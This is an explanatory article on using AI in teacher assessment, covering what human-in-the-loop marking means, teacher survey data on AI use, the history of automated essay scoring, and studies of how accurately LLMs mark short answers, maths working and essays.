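# AI in teacher assessment: what to automate and what educators should decide

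## What does assessing a student involve, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

Educational assessment means finding out what a student knows or can do and reporting it in a form other people can use. Teachers assess their own classes all year, and exam bodies assess whole age groups through public examinations. Both have used software for decades, mostly to score multiple-choice papers and short essays in language tests. Since 2023, when AI programs that write fluent text became widely available, they have also begun to use AI to draft questions, mark essays, write comments and flag work that a student may not have written. Most guidance allows this as long as a person stays "in the loop" for the decisions that matter. The phrase covers several quite different arrangements, which can be told apart by looking at the steps of assessment and which of them involve a person.

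### Thirty history essays

A teacher has her class of 30 students write a history essay that counts for 40% of their course grade. She starts by writing the question, such as "Why did the League of Nations fail to keep the peace in the 1930s?", and in doing so chooses what to measure. The question requires an explanation, so a student who can only list events in order will do badly, as she intends. Assessment specialists call the knowledge or skill she sets out to measure the construct.

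Next she writes the mark scheme (a rubric, in American usage), which sets out the criteria for awarding marks. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that England's exam regulator published in January 2026, distinguishes three kinds. An objective scheme gives one correct answer, and the marker checks for a match. A points-based scheme lists creditworthy elements, and the marker awards a point for each one present. A levels-based scheme describes degrees of quality, and the marker picks the description that fits best, then chooses an exact mark within that level. An essay needs the levels-based kind, so the history teacher allots 40 marks to argument, 40 to use of evidence and 20 to written expression, and describes weak, sound and strong work under each.

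When the essays come in, the teacher checks that each student wrote their own, which is easy if they wrote under supervision and much harder if they wrote at home. She marks each essay against the scheme and writes comments that tell the student what worked and what to change. She then calculates each student's course total, with the essay counting for 40%. Suppose one student gets 60 for the essay and averages 58 on the rest of the course. The total is 0.6 × 58 + 0.4 × 60 = 58.8. The school offers places in the advanced history class to students with 60 or more, so this student does not get one. If the teacher had given the essay 64, the total would have been 60.4. The student can appeal, and someone then looks at the essay again.

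Two competent teachers could easily differ by those four marks. An essay, Williamson notes, may have a range of legitimate marks, so when an exam body treats the senior examiner's mark as definitive, that mark is not correct in the same way as the answer to a sum.

Different assessments require expert judgement at different steps. In a multiple-choice test, experts use it to write the question and the answer key, and then any person or machine that can read a tick can do the marking. Exam bodies also use some judgement in standardisation, the training in which examiners learn to apply the mark scheme consistently and settle doubtful cases, such as which synonyms to accept. With the history essay, the teacher exercises much of the judgement while reading. Automating the marking therefore takes almost no judgement away from people in the multiple-choice test, but a great deal in the essay.

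### A comment, a mark, a grade and a decision

People call most of this "grading", but the word covers four different things. A comment is a remark to the student about the work. A mark is a number given to one piece of work using a mark scheme. A grade combines marks from across a course. An institution makes a decision when it admits, fails, places or punishes a student because of a grade or a suspicion.

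Mistakes in comments, marks and placement decisions differ in how easily they can be corrected. A student who gets a silly comment can ignore it or ask about it. A wrong mark is harder to notice once it is combined with other marks in a grade. By the time anyone questions a placement decision, the advanced class may be full. Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site, makes much the same distinction in an article on AI in schools, and argues that using the single word "correction" for comments, marks and guidance decisions blurs the debate.

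Using "grade" for several different tasks confuses discussion of AI in assessment. If a company advertises an AI that "grades essays" and a critic replies that AI should never "grade" students, they may not disagree. The company may mean that its product drafts comments, while the critic is thinking of who passes the course. The same confusion leads people to misapply evidence. A trial might find that students revise as well after AI comments as after a teacher's, but that doesn't show whether the software's marks are any good.

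Formative assessment is meant to help a student improve, and its mark has no lasting consequence. Summative assessment records a judgement of what the student has achieved. The same essay can be used for either. If the history teacher collects a draft in week five, comments on it and records nothing, the draft is formative work. If the student hands in nearly the same text in week ten and its mark counts towards the 40%, it is summative.

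A high-stakes decision is one with serious consequences for a student, such as passing, placement, certification or a misconduct penalty. Summative work often contributes to such decisions, but not always, and other work sometimes does too. Four marks on the history essay decide whether the student on 58.8 gets into the advanced class, but make no important difference to a student who averages 85. Even the week-five draft can lead to a high-stakes decision if the teacher suspects that someone else wrote it. A rule that confines AI to "low-stakes" work is therefore hard to apply, because a teacher often cannot tell which essays are near a cutoff until she has marked them and totalled the scores.

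Public examinations are simpler in this respect, since nearly every result may matter to somebody. Ofqual (2024), which regulates qualifications and exams in England, points out that employers and universities rely on the results. It counts about 11 million certificates a year from some 240 awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark the exams.

### From counting commas to language models

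Software that marks essays is older than the personal computer. Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, with early funding from the College Entrance Examination Board. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) describes his approach, which was to have a computer count features that tended to go along with what teachers value, without trying to understand the text. Page called the qualities teachers value, such as an apt choice of words, "trins", for intrinsic. He called the countable stand-ins "proxes", for approximations. Average word length and the number of commas were both proxes.

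Clerks typed 272 school essays onto punched cards, at least four teachers judged each one, and the computer counted 30 proxes per essay. Page's team then used multiple regression, a statistical procedure that finds a weight for each count so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the teachers' ratings. The sums correlated with the ratings at 0.71, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. (Page's paper of the year before had slightly different figures, 276 essays and, after a statistical adjustment, 0.65.)

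In a stricter test, the team derived weights from one set of essays and applied them to 138 essays by other students. Under the title "Which One is the Computer?", Page printed the correlations between every pair of five judges (four teachers and the computer). They ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he concluded that for practical purposes nobody could tell which judge was the computer. The result was remarkable for 1967, but it also shows how limited the teachers' agreement was, since no two teachers' scores correlated above 0.61.

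Page then put the project aside. According to Education Week (1995), students wrote in longhand and there were no personal computers, so schools had no way to use it. Interest returned in the 1990s, as large American tests added essays and typically needed two human judges for each. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, look back on what followed. Page had hoped to relieve overworked English teachers, but the most visible use turned out to be standardised testing. The Graduate Record Examination, for admission to graduate school, and the TOEFL test of English combine a software score with a human one, while the Pearson Test of English uses the software's score alone. (Both researchers work for Educational Testing Service, the company that runs the GRE and TOEFL.)

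Most of this history concerns writing in English rather than knowledge of a subject. The essays in this research, as Williamson describes them, are usually about 300 words long, and the software scores how well the student writes. Page acknowledged this gap in his 1966 list of objections: "We are talking awfully casually about grading subject matter like history." Researchers have since built programs that score short answers for content, mostly by comparing them with answers that people have already marked. An essay on the League of Nations is harder to score this way because a student may argue well for a view that nobody in the class has put forward before.

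Large language models (LLMs) are the newest stage of automated marking. An LLM is an AI system that produces text in reply to instructions, and the best-known examples are the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it, and it writes a reply by making such predictions one after another. Earlier essay-marking programs usually needed a stock of marked essays to learn from, often on the same question. With an LLM, a teacher can paste in the question, the mark scheme and a student's essay, and get back a mark and a comment. One teacher can therefore use automated marking for 30 essays on a question she has never set before. LLMs appeal to exam bodies for a similar reason, since England's exam papers are new each session and rarely come with marked answers in advance. However, an LLM can give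 the same essay a different mark on a second run, which could not happen with Page's weighted sum.

### Where a person can stand

Suppose the history teacher hands the marking to an LLM. She can then take one of four roles. The numbers in the table are for a case where she checks six essays when she monitors the software and two students appeal.

| Position | What the teacher does | Essays from this class that she reads | What happens if she does nothing |
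|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | Writes the question and mark scheme, marks a few old essays as examples | None | The software has no criteria to work from |
| In the loop | Approves or changes each proposed mark before a student sees it | 30 | No student gets a mark |
| Monitoring | Checks a sample, or looks at the average and spread of the marks | 6 | All 30 marks stand |
| After the software | Hears appeals | 2 | All 30 marks stand |

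A school's AI policy might promise that "a teacher reviews the result". For a class of 30, for example, that promise is true whether she is in the loop and reads all 30 essays, monitors a random sample of six, or only hears appeals and reads two. These arrangements protect students differently. If the software badly mismarks one essay, the sample has a one in five chance of including it. Students appeal only marks they think are too low, so appeals will never show her an essay that received 15 marks too many.

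The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop (roughly, monitoring) and human-in-command approaches, and datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, warns that these labels are not equivalent. Writing for teachers tends to use the terms more loosely. David Ross, a retired head of an American education organisation, lists four meanings of "human in the loop" in Getting Smart's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Buzzword*. They range from general supervision and "collaboration" to a person making the final decision.

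Approving every output can also be a stronger or weaker check. Ross praises a marking tool called Co-Grader, which will not send grades back to Google Classroom until the teacher clicks a button to confirm that she has read the feedback. The click doesn't show that she actually read it. Williamson cites legal researchers who argue that if a person approves an AI's output without challenging it, the AI is still the decision-maker. Some exam bodies have specialists who monitor statistics on automatically marked questions and may never open an individual answer. Williamson asks whether this counts as human review but doesn't answer the question.

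Human markers work under similar arrangements. In England's public exams, a mark usually comes from one examiner, and a second person is unlikely to check it unless the exam body picks it for quality control or the student's result is later reviewed.

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work in a regulated qualification. It told awarding organisations this in September 2023 and, Libnanews reports, kept the rule when it updated its policy in July 2026. The rule is based partly on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who does the marking "or the review of marking", as quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. The definition requires a person to be involved but doesn't specify how many of the 30 essays that person has to read. According to Williamson, how much human involvement would suffice is a key regulatory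 question.

People who want educators to stay in charge usually cite validity, transparency and privacy. They say a mark needs evidence that it means what people take it to mean, and that software may match teachers' marks without measuring what the teachers measure. They also say students should be able to get an explanation of their mark from someone who can defend it. Their privacy concern is that student work contains personal information, which a school puts at risk when it passes the work to an outside company's software.

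## Which assessment tasks do teachers already give to AI?

About six in ten American teachers say they use AI in their work, but far fewer use it to mark. The first figure includes lesson plans, letters to parents and worksheets as well as assessment, so it is a poor guide to how much marking teachers have handed over.

### From "uses AI" to "marks with AI"

The most detailed breakdown comes from Gallup's *Unlocking Six Weeks a Year With AI* (2025). Gallup, in partnership with the Walton Family Foundation, surveyed 2,232 US public school teachers online between 18 March and 11 April 2025. Sixty percent said they had used "any AI tools, like chatbots, adaptive learning systems, or other interactive AI platforms" for work or teaching that school year. A teacher who had asked a chatbot for a lesson idea once would count. Gallup then asked how often teachers used AI for particular tasks.

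| Task | Teachers using AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|
| Preparing to teach | 37% |
| Making worksheets, assignments, projects or activities | 33% |
| Modifying materials to meet student needs | 28% |
| Administrative work | 28% |
| Making assessments, quizzes or exit tickets (short end-of-lesson questions) | 25% |
| Grading and/or giving feedback | 16% |
| One-to-one instruction or tutoring | 14% |
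| Analysing patterns in student learning or achievement | 12% |

Three-quarters of teachers said they never used AI to grade or give feedback. The 16% figure overstates how many regularly use it for marking, because the question combined grading with feedback. A history teacher who used a chatbot to tidy up her comments but set every mark herself would be counted in the 16%.

Writing questions is more common, though teachers disagree about whether AI saves them time. Texas Public Radio's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) reports an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers in which six in ten had used AI for work. Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, said writing multiple-choice questions used to take her an hour or more and now takes five minutes with AI. Joann Purcell, who teaches maths near Chicago, finds so many mistakes in AI-written maths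 questions that she might as well write her own.

Teachers of older students may use AI more often to check whether AI wrote an essay than to mark one. *Teachers are worried about students cheating with AI*, in the newsletter kolaking, cites a 2025 national survey in which 43% of US public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 regularly used AI-detection tools. That figure is not directly comparable with Gallup's 16%, because Gallup's survey also covers elementary schools.

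Teachers' overall use of AI has hardly changed in the newest surveys. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports Gallup's figure of 59% for the 2025-26 school year, which is within the earlier survey's 2.5-point margin of error. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Education Week, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 590 teachers conducted between August and October 2026. Of these teachers, 62% said they used AI tools in their classrooms "a little, some, or a lot", compared with 61% in 2025 and 34% in 2023.

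Other surveys give quite different numbers. A Center for Democracy & Technology survey found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024-25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), 25 points above Gallup's figure for the same year. RAND, a research organisation, found that use of AI for maths teaching rose from 45% to 74% between 2025 and 2026. Education Week reports this rise alongside its own flat trend. Differences in wording and in who answered probably explain some of this. None of these overall figures shows whether teachers are marking with AI more than they did in spring 2025.

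Most teachers decide for themselves whether to use AI for grading and feedback. Gallup surveyed 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026 for *Closing the Expectations Gap* (2026), and 58% had received no guidance on using AI for these tasks. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports that among teachers who had received guidance, 36% felt encouraged to use AI this way and 10% felt discouraged, the highest rate of discouragement for any task. The other 54% said the guidance neither encouraged nor discouraged it. A national principle that a person must stay in the loop has little effect in a school that has never told its teachers what it expects.

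### The hours teachers say they save

Gallup's 2025 survey is also the source of the widely repeated figure that teachers who use AI at least weekly, about a third of the total, save 5.9 hours a week. Rather than timing teachers, Gallup asked them which tasks AI made quicker or slower and had them estimate the hours, to the nearest half hour, for each of six tasks, including making assessments and grading. It then trimmed the most extreme answers and added up the rest. Over 37.4 contracted weeks, 5.9 hours a week comes to about 221 hours a year, or roughly six working weeks.

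An estimate built this way could easily be too high. Few people know how long a worksheet would have taken them without AI, and errors on six tasks add up if they are in the same direction. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, 63% put the saving at two hours a week or less. The two results may be compatible, since the poll included occasional users, and Gallup's monthly users reported saving only 2.9 hours. But a school can't tell from either figure how much time AI would save on marking alone.

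### What professors ask a chatbot to do

Unlike surveys, records of actual use don't depend on what teachers remember or are willing to admit. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, analysed about 74,000 conversations from accounts with higher-education email addresses. Its software sorted them by task and by whether the person worked with the chatbot ("augmentation") or handed the task over to it ("automation").

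Developing curricula accounted for 57% of the conversations Anthropic analyzed, and assessing students for only 7%. Yet Anthropic classed 48.9% of the grading-related conversations as automation-heavy, against less than a quarter for teaching and classroom instruction, and called this concerning. If the 7% and the 48.9% describe the same conversations, someone largely delegated the work in about 2,500 conversations. In a companion survey of 22 staff at Northeastern University, all early adopters of AI, professors rated grading as the task AI did least well. One had tried having a language model grade papers and found the results "simply not good enough for me".

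These data come from a company studying its own users, and they leave out schoolteachers. The filter kept only about 1.5% of the conversations from those email addresses. The category behind the 48.9% also includes keeping student records, which is much less worrying to delegate than marking. WBHM's *Research, curriculum and grading* adds that the data cover 11 days in late May and early June, when many universities are finishing their year, so the share of grading may be unusual. Anthropic also could not see what happened after the conversations, such as whether a professor who asked for a mark copied it into the gradebook or used it as a second opinion on her own.

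### What 19 teachers accepted and what they distrusted

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 teachers in Washington State who tried AI marking with their own classes in spring 2025, as part of a seven-week project on a platform called Colleague AI. The researchers recruited teachers through school districts and paid them, according to the project's fuller report, *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025). Most (57%) had never used AI in assessment. In this "co-design" study, the teachers' comments informed changes to the product, and both papers have authors from the company that makes Colleague AI.

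Each teacher set an assessment suited to the class and could have the platform draft a mark scheme. Students submitted their work, and the software produced comments and a score. Teachers could make the exercise formative by letting students see the comments and resubmit, or they could allow only one attempt. Either way, the teacher reviewed the AI's output before returning feedback and a grade. The classes submitted 936 pieces of work.

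Thirteen of the 19 teachers returned surveys, and over 60% of those said they could use the AI's mark schemes, usually with minor changes. About a quarter never tried them. Opinion on the AI's comments was more divided. While 57% found them clear and useful to somebody, 42% did not, including 18% who called them incorrect or misleading, though that is only two or three teachers. In interviews, teachers praised the comments as a first draft that picked up students' misunderstandings.

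Some teachers distrusted the scores AI gave. A marine biology teacher set an assessment worth 10 points, and the software scored some students out of 20. An engineering teacher found that it took off points for things the mark scheme didn't mention. Puzzled students asked an English teacher why such positive comments came with such a low score.

The teachers in the pilot may have trusted the AI's comments partly because comments are hard to check. A score out of 20 on a 10-point task is an obvious mistake, but a comment that misreads a student's argument takes much longer to spot because the teacher has to go back to the student's work. The pilot therefore doesn't establish that AI is reliable at writing comments but not at marking.

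The researchers heard about students' reactions only from teachers. Students liked how quickly AI gave feedback. One English teacher said her students normally wait two or three weeks for her to mark their writing. Some struggling students gained confidence from getting feedback before they shared their work, while others found there was too much of it. When a science teacher asked her class whether AI could mark everything, they all said no. "They want to know I'm reading their work," she said. They wanted her to see their jokes and emotions, though they thought AI would be great for checking work before handing it in. She thought AI's feedback was better than hers.

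Tian and colleagues conclude that AI should give first-pass feedback while teachers keep the final say on grades. This fits what the teachers told them, but those accounts are weak evidence that teachers did keep the final say. In the typical class the software scored 92% of the submitted work, and the paper doesn't report how many of those scores teachers changed. The researchers relied on platform logs and teachers' own accounts and observed no lessons. The teachers were also volunteers from one region and were probably keener on AI than most.

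### Keeping a person in the loop

Participants in a larger British project found that a human in the loop "can be hard to maintain in practice", according to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*. Jisc, which provides digital services to UK colleges and universities, ran year-long pilots of three marking and feedback tools (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic) with staff from 38 institutions. Participants identified parallel marking as one way to build in human review. A person and the software mark the same work independently, and someone reviews the large differences.

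In parallel marking, the history teacher can't simply approve the AI's marks because she hasn't seen them. This keeps her judgement independent, but she has to mark all 30 essays herself. She gains a second opinion without saving any marking time. That may be worthwhile in an exam that decides university places, but it is a poor choice for a teacher who turned to AI because she was behind with her marking.

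Participants also found that the tools gave more accurate and consistent results when staff wrote explicit criteria from the start, and they judged formative assessment the most effective and lowest-risk use. These are initial findings from a short announcement, which gives no figures for how often human review lapsed or how much accuracy improved, and the products' developers took part. Still, the finding about human review is hard to attribute to promotion, because it is awkward for anyone selling a marking tool on the promise that a teacher stays in charge.

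### What teachers learn from marking

Some teachers would object to handing over marking even if the software did it perfectly. In September 2026 New Zealand's secondary teachers' union, the Post Primary Teachers' Association, discussed a paper urging its members to keep control of marking. According to the Otago Daily Times, the paper describes marking as the way "the profession learns, maintains standards, and ensures fairness". Teachers who mark external exams say it deepens their understanding of standards, how students respond and what examiners expect. Many teachers also "know" their students through marking.

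The first claim is that teachers build expertise by marking. A mark scheme that calls an argument "sound" means little to a new teacher until she has read a few dozen arguments and heard colleagues disagree about them. The exam system needs people with that knowledge to write future mark schemes, hear appeals and notice when the software goes wrong. New Zealand's exam authority already uses AI on some national tests, and the paper says the number of human check markers on them fell from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. That decline could leave fewer people able to check the software in ten years.

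In *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Peetz Stephens, 2026), Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, says that giving a student feedback also conveys "I paid attention to what you said". The Washington science class wanted the same attention from their teacher. But she could read their essays, including the jokes, without having to decide between a 62 and a 64, so students' wish for attention is a better argument for reading their work than for marking it.

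The paper's argument that marking trains teachers relies on teachers' own descriptions, and a union has an interest in keeping work with its members. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't mean teachers must mark everything. A department could mark 20 essays together each term, argue over them, and learn more than its members would by marking 300 alone.

The main reply is that marking takes time away from teaching. If the history teacher spends 15 minutes on each essay, a class of 30 takes her seven and a half hours, which she could spend planning lessons or helping students who are stuck. The union paper acknowledges that many members expect AI to save them a lot of time, and some are "all for it" so long as a teacher remains responsible. In Gallup's latest survey, 64% of the teachers who used AI said it freed up time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Utecht (2026) notes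 in *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* that only 7% said they lost time by using it.

That reply works only if the saved hours benefit students, and they may not. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reports YouGov data from August 2026 in which about 80% of teachers used AI, but only 35% were working fewer hours and 55% were working the same. The saved time was going to other work. Students may still come out ahead if that work is preparing better lessons, but they lose out if their teacher has stopped reading their essays only to do more administration.

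## How accurately does software mark student work?

Software marks closed questions as accurately as its answer key allows, and it can come close to a trained marker on short answers if the mark scheme is explicit. Essays are harder. The best LLMs rank essays nearly as well as a second examiner, but many of them mark the whole class too harshly or too generously, by an amount that depends on the model. Published agreement figures often don't show this error, so it helps to know how software arrives at a mark and what the figures measure.

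### Five ways to produce a mark

Williamson's paper for Ofqual covers marking systems that range from fixed rules to general-purpose LLMs. These systems differ in what people contribute before marking starts and in whether the same answer always gets the same mark.

The simplest systems use fixed rules. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", an examiner lists the answers that earn the mark, perhaps including "Canbera" because the question tests geography, not spelling. The software checks each student's answer against the list. The examiner uses judgement only in writing the list, and the same answer always gets the same mark. If the examiner forgot an acceptable answer, every student who gave it loses the mark, but adding it to the list corrects all their marks.

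A feature-based system, such as Page's, marks an essay with a weighted sum of countable features. With invented weights, the formula might be 20 + 5 × average word length + 0.5 × number of commas. An essay with 30 commas and an average word length of 5 letters would get 20 + 25 + 15 = 60. The formula depends on human judgement, because people choose the features and the computer derives the weights from teachers' marks. An expert can read the formula and see where the 60 came from, and the same essay will get 60 every time.

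Developers can also have the computer select the features. They train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, on answers that people have already marked. Training changes the values until the network's output comes close to the human marks, so the judgement comes from the people who marked those answers. Since nobody specifies the features, the network may give weight to length or vocabulary where the markers cared about argument, and Williamson says developers have to investigate whether it does. The values stay fixed after training, so the same answer gets the same mark.

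A fine-tuned LLM is a general language model that developers have trained further on marked answers. As with the network, human judgement enters through those marks. The exam body can control the marked answers but not the general text on which the LLM's maker first trained it.

A general LLM can mark student work without any marked answers. The teacher's judgement shapes its marks through the mark scheme, the wording of her instructions and any sample answers she includes. An LLM usually picks each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can give the same essay different marks on two runs. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Williamson warns that a fine-tuned LLM may vary in this way too.

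She treats each system's reliability as an empirical question and argues that the evidence has to come from the particular qualification, with its own students and question types. Her paper doesn't rank the systems by accuracy.

### What agreement figures measure

Most studies judge software by comparing its marks with a person's. The simplest measure is exact agreement:

exact agreement = scripts on which the two marks match ÷ all scripts

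Suppose a person and a piece of software each decide whether 100 scripts pass or fail.

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Software fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The software and the person agree on 80 + 5 = 85 scripts, so exact agreement is 85%. Software that passed all 100 scripts without reading them would also agree with the person on 85.

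Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A is exact agreement, and C is the agreement expected by chance if each marker kept the same pass rate but ignored the content of the scripts. The person passes 85% and the software 90%, so by chance both would pass 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of the scripts and both would fail 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. C is therefore 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. Software that passed everyone would have a kappa of 0.

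The table also shows that the software passed 10 of the 15 scripts the person failed, which can't be seen from either figure. If this were a first-aid certificate, the software would pass two-thirds of the candidates the person would have failed.

Pass or fail is a two-point scale. On a longer one, most researchers use quadratic weighted kappa, because ordinary kappa treats a miss by one mark as no better than a miss by five. The formula is:

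quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)²

O is the share of scripts that got mark i from the person and mark j from the software, E is the share expected by chance, and k is the number of marks on the scale. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between the two marks. On a six-point scale, a one-mark gap has a weight of 1/25 and a five-mark gap a weight of 1.

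Quadratic weighted kappa can also make software look more accurate than it is. Imagine 100 essays on a six-point scale, where a person gives 20 essays each of the marks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the software always gives one mark less. Their marks never match, but the average squared gap between them is only 1, compared with 5 if the marks were paired at random, so kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Correlation, which measures only whether marks rise and fall together, would be a perfect 1. If the pass mark is 4, the software fails 20 students whom the person passed.

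Researchers often attach labels to these numbers. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adopts a scale in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "good" and anything higher "very good". The software that marks every essay one point too low falls in the "good" band.

### Closed questions and short answers

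The accuracy of marking software is rarely in doubt on closed questions, but problems start when students can answer in their own words. *Can artificial intelligence read our handwriting?* compared ChatGPT with human raters on copying, dictation and free writing by a single group of primary pupils. It found no significant difference in total scores, but a significant difference in free writing scores.

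How accurately software marks short answers depends much on the mark scheme. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, Morjaria and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 mark 60 short answers by medical students. It was too generous by about 0.4 of a mark on a five-point scale when it had no mark scheme written for the question, but not when it had one. Yiğiter and Boduroğlu had ChatGPT-4o mark handwritten answers by Turkish undergraduates, and its agreement with human markers was low without standard criteria and high with them. In a larger test by Grévisse, on 2,288 answers from medical students in three languages, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro reached only moderate agreement with experts.

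Some more recent results are better. In *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT and human evaluators marked short descriptive answers, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two markers), was 0.67 to 0.72 on one question and 0.78 to 0.84 on another that ChatGPT had written. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) tested GPT-5 on schoolchildren's science answers. Its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.831, which counts as very good, but it gave exactly the human mark on only 58.2% of answers. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human mark on about 55%. GPT-5 Mini came within one mark on 92.5%, so most of its misses were small. That is probably fine for homework, but in a test with ten such questions, small errors can add up if they mostly go in the same direction.

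Software and people have difficulty marking much the same answers. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) found that GPT-4o marked physics exam answers much as human raters did when a student had clearly understood the problem or clearly hadn't. When the reasoning was partial or ambiguous, GPT-4o agreed less with the human raters, who also agreed less with each other. Software could still save a lot of work here, but mostly on answers that a person could mark quickly.

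### Mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, a student's working is harder for software to mark than the final answer, which is either right or wrong. A student may reach the wrong answer by a sound method or the right one by luck.

In a study published in October 2026, Hasan Fehmi Özdemir compared three teachers' marking with that of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek, according to Libnanews. They marked written answers by 196 students in Şırnak, Turkey. The tools had the teachers' mark scheme but no marked examples. They ranked the students in a broadly similar order to the teachers, but matched the human marks exactly in only about three cases in ten. Some also gave students credit for reasoning that wasn't in the answer.

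Agreement on three marks in ten is low, but that doesn't mean the other seven were wrong, since the teachers could also disagree with one another. The invented reasoning is more worrying. If the software gives a mark for a step the student never wrote, a teacher who reads only the software's explanation will find it convincing. Leaving doubtful cases to people helps, but there can be many of them. In Kortemeyer's (2025) calculus experiment, AI reached human-level accuracy under strict settings that left roughly 70% of the items for people to mark.

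### Essays

Essays are the most studied type of student work. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies, published up to August 2025, that compared LLMs with human markers. Most reported agreement between 0.30 and 0.80, which includes both "fair" and "good" agreement. The lowest figure was −0.10 (worse than chance) and the highest was 0.97. They didn't calculate an average because the studies used different measures and some reported only their best result. This selective reporting probably makes the published range somewhat too high.

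The instructions given to the model explain some of the spread. In one of the 65 studies, ChatGPT's kappa was 0.14 when the researchers gave it only a description of each score range, and 0.53 once they added sample essays. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5. LLMs also tended to agree more closely with people on well-known public collections of essays than on smaller classroom sets.

The research has two large gaps for history teachers. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the 65 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, so most of the evidence concerns models that were already old by 2026. Also, 55 of the studies used essays from language learning, such as English compositions by foreign students, while only seven used essays that tested knowledge of a subject. One of those seven had GPT-4 mark physics essays and reported a correlation of up to 0.91 with trainee physics teachers, so models may be able to mark subject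 essays well. But very little of the evidence covers questions like "Why did the League of Nations fail?"

Her mark scheme also asks for separate marks for argument, evidence and expression. This is called an analytic scheme, while a holistic scheme gives one overall mark. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared the two using LLMs that anyone can download. The table shows agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, for three of the five models, each with the better of two sets of instructions.

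| Essays | Marks per essay | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (US students, grades 6–10) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| DREsS (learners of English) | 3 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| ELLIPSE (learners of English) | 6 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Agreement fell as the number of separate marks rose. The comparison can't show that the mark scheme caused this, because the students and the criteria also changed. The largest model, with 405 billion adjustable values, did no better than the one with 70 billion. Giving the models the full text of the mark scheme improved their overall marks, but a bare list of criteria usually worked better for separate marks. The models were especially harsh on grammar and similar matters of correctness, and consistently enough that a small set of human-marked essays revealed the pattern.

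### Harsh and generous models

Harsh marking is a large part of the problem. In the most thorough study of it, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs each mark the same 977 essays three times. The essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. He pre-registered the study, writing down his hypotheses and rules of analysis before collecting any data.

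The 12 models' marks had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks, so a school choosing by correlation would have seen little difference between them. But their average marks differed by up to 219 points, from 30 above the human average for Llama 3.3 70B to 189 below it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale of 100, an essay that a person gave 60 would get 63 from Llama and 41 from Claude, on average.

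A newer model can mark essays less accurately than the one it replaced. Sonnet 4.6, one of the few models released in 2026 with published marking results, was harsher than Sonnet 4.5. It was slightly better at ranking essays (a correlation with human marks of 0.53, against 0.51), but its marks agreed with the human marks much less (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.25, against 0.36).

The human marks in this part of the study came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers, so the comparison between the models' harshness and people's is only rough. The 219-point spread between models doesn't depend on the human marks, and it is the more troubling result. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, discloses that he relied heavily on LLMs for the analysis and drafting, and he has released the data for others to check.

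Other studies have found LLMs too generous. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports this at universities, and ChatGPT-4 was generous with the medical students' short answers. These studies used different models, tasks and mark schemes, so a teacher can't assume that AI will be generous and deduct a fixed number of marks.

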